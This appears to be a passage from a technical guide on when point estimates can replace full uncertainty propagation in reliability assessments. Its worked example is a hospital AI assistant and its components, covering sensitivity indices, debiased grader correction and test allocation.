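Carrying a distribution for every number takes work, and a single value sometimes leads to the same conclusion. Manderson and Goudie say that passing on point estimates sometimes gives acceptable results. In their intensive-care study, fixing the fluid trajectories changed the results little, but fixing the event times changed them a lot. An assessor can justify a single value by showing that the quantity contributes little variance, that small errors in it barely affect the result, that the value is a conservative limit, or that every plausible value leads to the same decision.

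### When the estimate contributes little variance

Let *v* be the share of the result's variance due to uncertainty about the upstream quantity. If the result depends roughly linearly on that quantity, *v* is approximately the squared slope times the quantity's variance, divided by the result's total variance.

A plug-in analysis keeps only 1 − *v* of the variance, so its standard deviation is √(1 − *v*) times the correct one. Its nominal 95% interval therefore extends 1.96√(1 − *v*) correct standard deviations to each side. If the errors are normal and the estimate is unbiased, the coverage is

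2Φ(1.96√(1 − *v*)) − 1

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. When *v* is 50%, for example, the interval extends 1.39 standard deviations to each side and covers the true value 83% of the time. Safety claims usually need only an upper limit, which extends 1.645√(1 − *v*) standard deviations above the estimate.

| Share of variance left out (*v*) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Chance that the true value exceeds a nominal 95% upper limit |
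|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 94% | 6% |
| 25% | 91% | 8% |
| 50% | 83% | 12% |
| 75% | 67% | 21% |
| 90% | 46% | 30% |

A share of 10% is therefore usually harmless, and coverage stays above 90% until the share reaches about 30%. Missing variance matters more at higher confidence levels. With half the variance missing, a nominal 99% upper limit is too low 5% of the time instead of 1%.

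If ten independent inputs each contribute 5% of the variance, fixing any one of them at a single value looks safe, but fixing all ten leaves out half the variance. The assessor should therefore calculate *v* for all the fixed inputs together.

The slope formula can also understate the share when uncertain inputs multiply each other. Suppose the hospital's two output checkers have independent miss rates, each with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of the product is (0.01 + 0.01)² − 0.01² = 0.0003. The slope formula attributes 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001 to each checker. The remaining third comes from the two rates being high or low together by chance.

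Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, describe two measures that separate these effects. For a result *y* and an input *xᵢ*, they are

- First-order index: *Sᵢ* = Var(E[*y* | *xᵢ*]) / Var(*y*)
- Total-order index: *Tᵢ* = E[Var(*y* | all inputs except *xᵢ*)] / Var(*y*)

The first-order index, *S*, is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if the assessor learned the input's true value. The total-order index, *T*, also includes the input's joint effects with other inputs, so it is the one to check before fixing a value. For each checker, *S* is one third and *T* is two thirds, so learning one checker's true miss rate would remove only one third of the variance, but fixing it at 10% would hide two thirds. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that the two indices are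 equal only if the input's effect simply adds to the effect of the others.

To estimate *T* by simulation, an assessor can repeatedly draw a full set of rates, redraw only the rate in question, and record the change in the result. *T* is half the average squared change, divided by the total variance.

The variance share has limits. Puy and colleagues warn that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the result is highly skewed or has several peaks, as joint miss rates often are. The share also reflects only the uncertainty the assessor included. The contaminated benchmark of 10,000 recordings would contribute almost no variance to a claim about the transcriber, even though its score was 8 points too high.

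### When small errors barely affect the result

Some calculations are designed so that small errors in an upstream estimate cancel out. *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Newey and McFadden, 1994) gives a simple way to recognise them. If the second estimate would still settle on the right answer as the data grows, even if the first settled on a slightly wrong value, the analyst can ignore the first estimate's uncertainty in large samples. For example, when a regression gives noisy observations less weight, slightly wrong weights make the result less precise but don't shift it.

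A plain product of success rates fails this test. When three components each have a success rate of 98%, the slope of the product with respect to any one of them is 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96, so an error of one percentage point in the transcriber's rate changes the system's rate by almost a full point. For redundant checkers the slope is smaller, but the proportional error is the same, so underestimating one checker's miss rate by 20% also underestimates the joint miss rate by 20%.

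Newey and McFadden explain that ignoring the first step's error understates the variance if the errors in the two steps are uncorrelated. With separate, independent test sets, they would be uncorrelated. Ignoring the first step's error can also overstate the variance, which would make the interval conservative, but Newey and McFadden describe such cases as somewhat rare.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, apply a similar idea when machine learning performs the first step. They write the second step as a formula *ψ*(*W*; *θ*, *η*), where *W* is the data, *θ* is the quantity of interest and *η* is the upstream quantity. The formula averages zero at the true values *θ*₀ and *η*₀. It has a property called Neyman orthogonality if, for every candidate value *η* near the truth,

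d/d*r* E[*ψ*(*W*; *θ*₀, *η*₀ + *r*(*η* − *η*₀))] = 0 at *r* = 0

A small error in the upstream value, in any direction, leaves the average at zero, apart from terms that depend on the square of the error.

The hospital can use this to estimate how often its drafting model writes a faulty order. In the earlier example, a second language model graded 1,000 orders and flagged 8%. Suppose doctors now check 200 of those orders, chosen at random. The grader flagged 16 of the 200, but the doctors find only 7 faulty ones, so it flagged 9 too many, or 4.5% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 8% − 4.5% = 3.5%. In general, it is

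(average grade over all orders) + (average of the doctor's verdict minus the grade over the checked orders)

with a grade or verdict of 1 for a faulty order and 0 for a sound one. If the grader had flagged 20% of all orders and 40 of the 200, the estimate would still be 20% − 16.5% = 3.5%. Any systematic error in the grades raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount on average. The hospital can therefore use the grades without knowing the grader's error rates, provided nobody adjusted the grader using the same 200 verdicts.

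A poor grader still adds noise. With the error rates in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, slightly larger than the 1.3 points from the doctors' 200 verdicts alone.

If doctors choose which orders to check, the hospital must also estimate each order's chance of being checked and weight each checked order by the inverse of that chance. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula of this kind for treatment effects and explains that it is orthogonal. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the estimated chances and the predicted fault rates. If the estimated chances are 10% too high and the predicted fault rates are 5 points too high, the final estimate is off by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points.

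The product of two large errors can still be large. The usual theory requires the first-step error to shrink faster than *n* to the power −1/4, where *n* is the number of observations. Ahrens and colleagues point out that many standard machine-learning tools are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. When they reanalysed a study of an online labour market, different reasonable choices of tool led to substantially different conclusions.

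### When the value is a conservative limit

A supplier could pass on an upper limit for its component's failure rate instead of a best estimate. If a higher component failure rate never lowers the system's failure rate, calculating with the upper limit gives an upper limit for the system. The hospital can then calculate with one number from the supplier, but it must also know how likely that number is to be wrong.

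Suppose a supplier has 95% confidence that its transcriber fails in at most 3% of consultations, and the hospital has 95% confidence that the other components fail in at most 2%. If both limits hold, the assistant fails in at most 5% of consultations. Each limit has a 5% chance of error, and these chances can add up to 10%, so the hospital can claim only 90% confidence in that conclusion. Reporting 95% would treat the supplier's limit as certain. To claim 95% using the Bonferroni correction, the hospital would need 97.5% confidence in each limit.

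An upper limit also doesn't show how far the failure rate might exceed it. If an assessor is 95% sure that a rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and knows nothing else, the mean rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. This matters when a regulator compares the mean risk with its own limit, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally does.

An assumed value that seems cautious can also make the estimated fault rate too low. In the earlier example, correcting for a grader with 95% specificity gave a fault rate of 3.5%. An assessor who distrusts the grader might assume a specificity of 92% instead, but the formula would then count every flag as a false alarm and give a fault rate of zero. Assuming 98% gives a fault rate of 6.8%, so the cautious choice here is to assume that the grader raises fewer false alarms.

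### When every plausible value leads to the same decision

An assessor can often check this by calculating the result twice, once with every uncertain rate at its best plausible value and once with every rate at its worst. If both results are on the same side of the limit, the exact rates don't matter for that decision.

For a component that passed 98 of 100 tests, the 95% interval for its failure rate is about 0.6% to 7.0%. If three such components run in series, the system's failure rate is 1.8% if all three are at the low end of that interval and 19.6% if all three are at the high end. A hospital that accepts a failure rate of up to 25% can use single values because its limit is above this range, but a hospital with a 10% limit can't because its limit falls inside the range. The upper end of each component's interval has a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the first hospital can be at least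 92.5% confident that the system meets its limit. It would have to repeat the check if it later adopted a stricter limit.

Analysts often change one input at a time and leave the others at their best estimates, which can miss the worst cases. Suppose the best estimate of the miss rate is 10% for each of the two checkers, but 30% is plausible, and the hospital will accept a joint miss rate of up to 5%. Raising only one checker's rate to 30% gives a joint rate of 3%, so the system passes whichever rate is raised. If both rates are 30%, the joint rate is 9% and the system fails.

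A central value of zero is even more misleading. If the second checker missed none of 30 test errors and the assessor enters its miss rate as zero, the calculated joint miss rate will be zero however many errors the first checker misses. Yet by the rule of three, the second checker could miss about 10% of errors.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) represent the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, so every tested point lies within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces. This sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

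Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why analysts still change one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, and the analyst usually trusts the central values. A full analysis may also produce a range too wide to please whoever commissioned it.

The two-calculation check avoids the problem only if the system's failure rate rises with every component's failure rate. Otherwise the worst case might be in the middle of an input's range, or combine a high value of one input with a low value of another. The assessor then needs to vary all the inputs together, for instance in a Monte Carlo simulation.

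### Is propagating the uncertainty worth the cost?

For the hospital assistant, the extra computation is negligible because each draw only requires multiplying three numbers. It can be substantial when every draw means refitting a statistical model or rerunning an AI agent, and an assessor might then object that the analysis isn't worth the effort.

A small pilot can show whether the full analysis is necessary. The assessor runs the later stage repeatedly for each of perhaps 20 draws of the upstream quantity and records the mean and variance of the results for each draw. Following the law of total variance, the assessor then estimates *v* by dividing the variance of the 20 means by the sum of that variance and the average of the 20 variances. A variance estimated from 20 draws is accurate only to within about a third, but that is enough to distinguish a *v* of 2% from one of 50%.

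Frazier and Nott reduce the computation further by replacing the later stage's full posterior with a normal approximation for each draw. On the HPV data, where uncertainty about infection rates dominates the result, the approximation closely matched a nearly exact calculation. It also reproduced the skew in the final distribution, even though each normal approximation is symmetric, because the skew came from uncertainty about the infection rates.

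The same shares show where further testing would help most. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) applies both indices to a system's probability of failure. It uses the first-order index to choose which inputs to measure next and the total-order index to decide which inputs can be fixed at a single value.

Ranking components by their first-order index alone assumes that learning each rate costs the same, as *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) points out. The assessor can allow for cost as follows. If component *i* has failure rate *pᵢ*, slope *gᵢ* and *nᵢ* tests so far, it contributes about *gᵢ*²*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*nᵢ* to the variance. One more test reduces this by roughly a fraction 1/*nᵢ*. The best component to test next is therefore the one with the largest value of

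(contribution to the variance) / (*nᵢ* × cost of one test)

This ranking assumes that the inputs are independent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that fixing one input also affects every input correlated with it. Components that share an unknown failure rate should therefore count as one input, since testing one also provides information about the others.

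### A decision for the hospital

Suppose the hospital will accept its assistant only if there is at most a 5% probability that the failure rate exceeds 5%. The three components have had very different amounts of testing, all on the kind of input they receive inside the assistant. With uniform priors and independent rates, the results are:

| Component | Failures in tests | Mean failure rate | Standard deviation (points) | Share of the variance |
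|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | 20 in 2,000 | 1.05% | 0.23 | 4% |
| Drafting model | 4 in 200 | 2.48% | 1.09 | 94% |
| Order-entry tool | 2 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.17 | 2% |

Multiplying the observed pass rates gives a system failure rate of 3.2%, which is below the 5% limit. Including all the uncertainty raises the mean failure rate to 3.8% and gives about a 14% probability of exceeding the limit, so the hospital can't accept the assistant yet.

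Single values would have been good enough for the transcriber and the order-entry tool, which together contribute only 6% of the variance. Fixing both at their means gives a 13% probability of exceeding the limit, which leads to the same decision.

The hospital can afford 400 more tests. By the formula above, one test of the drafting model reduces the variance more than 200 times as much as one test of either other component, so the drafting model would be the best one to test even if each of its tests cost 100 times as much. Running all 400 tests on the transcriber would leave the probability of exceeding the limit at about 14%.

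The hospital tests the drafting model further and finds 8 more failures, for a total of 12 in 600. The observed failure rate is still 2%, but the probability that the assistant exceeds the limit falls to about 1.7%, so the hospital accepts the assistant. The Jeffreys prior gives a lower probability here and would lead to the same decision.

The other two components now contribute about 18% of the variance, because the drafting model's contribution has shrunk. Using single values for both would lower the estimated probability of exceeding the limit from 1.7% to 1.2%. That wouldn't change this decision, but it could if the hospital required a probability below 1.5%.

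The extra tests could also have gone badly. If the drafting model had failed 16 of the 400, the probability of exceeding the limit would have risen above a third. The hospital would then have had good reason to look for a better drafting model before paying for more tests.
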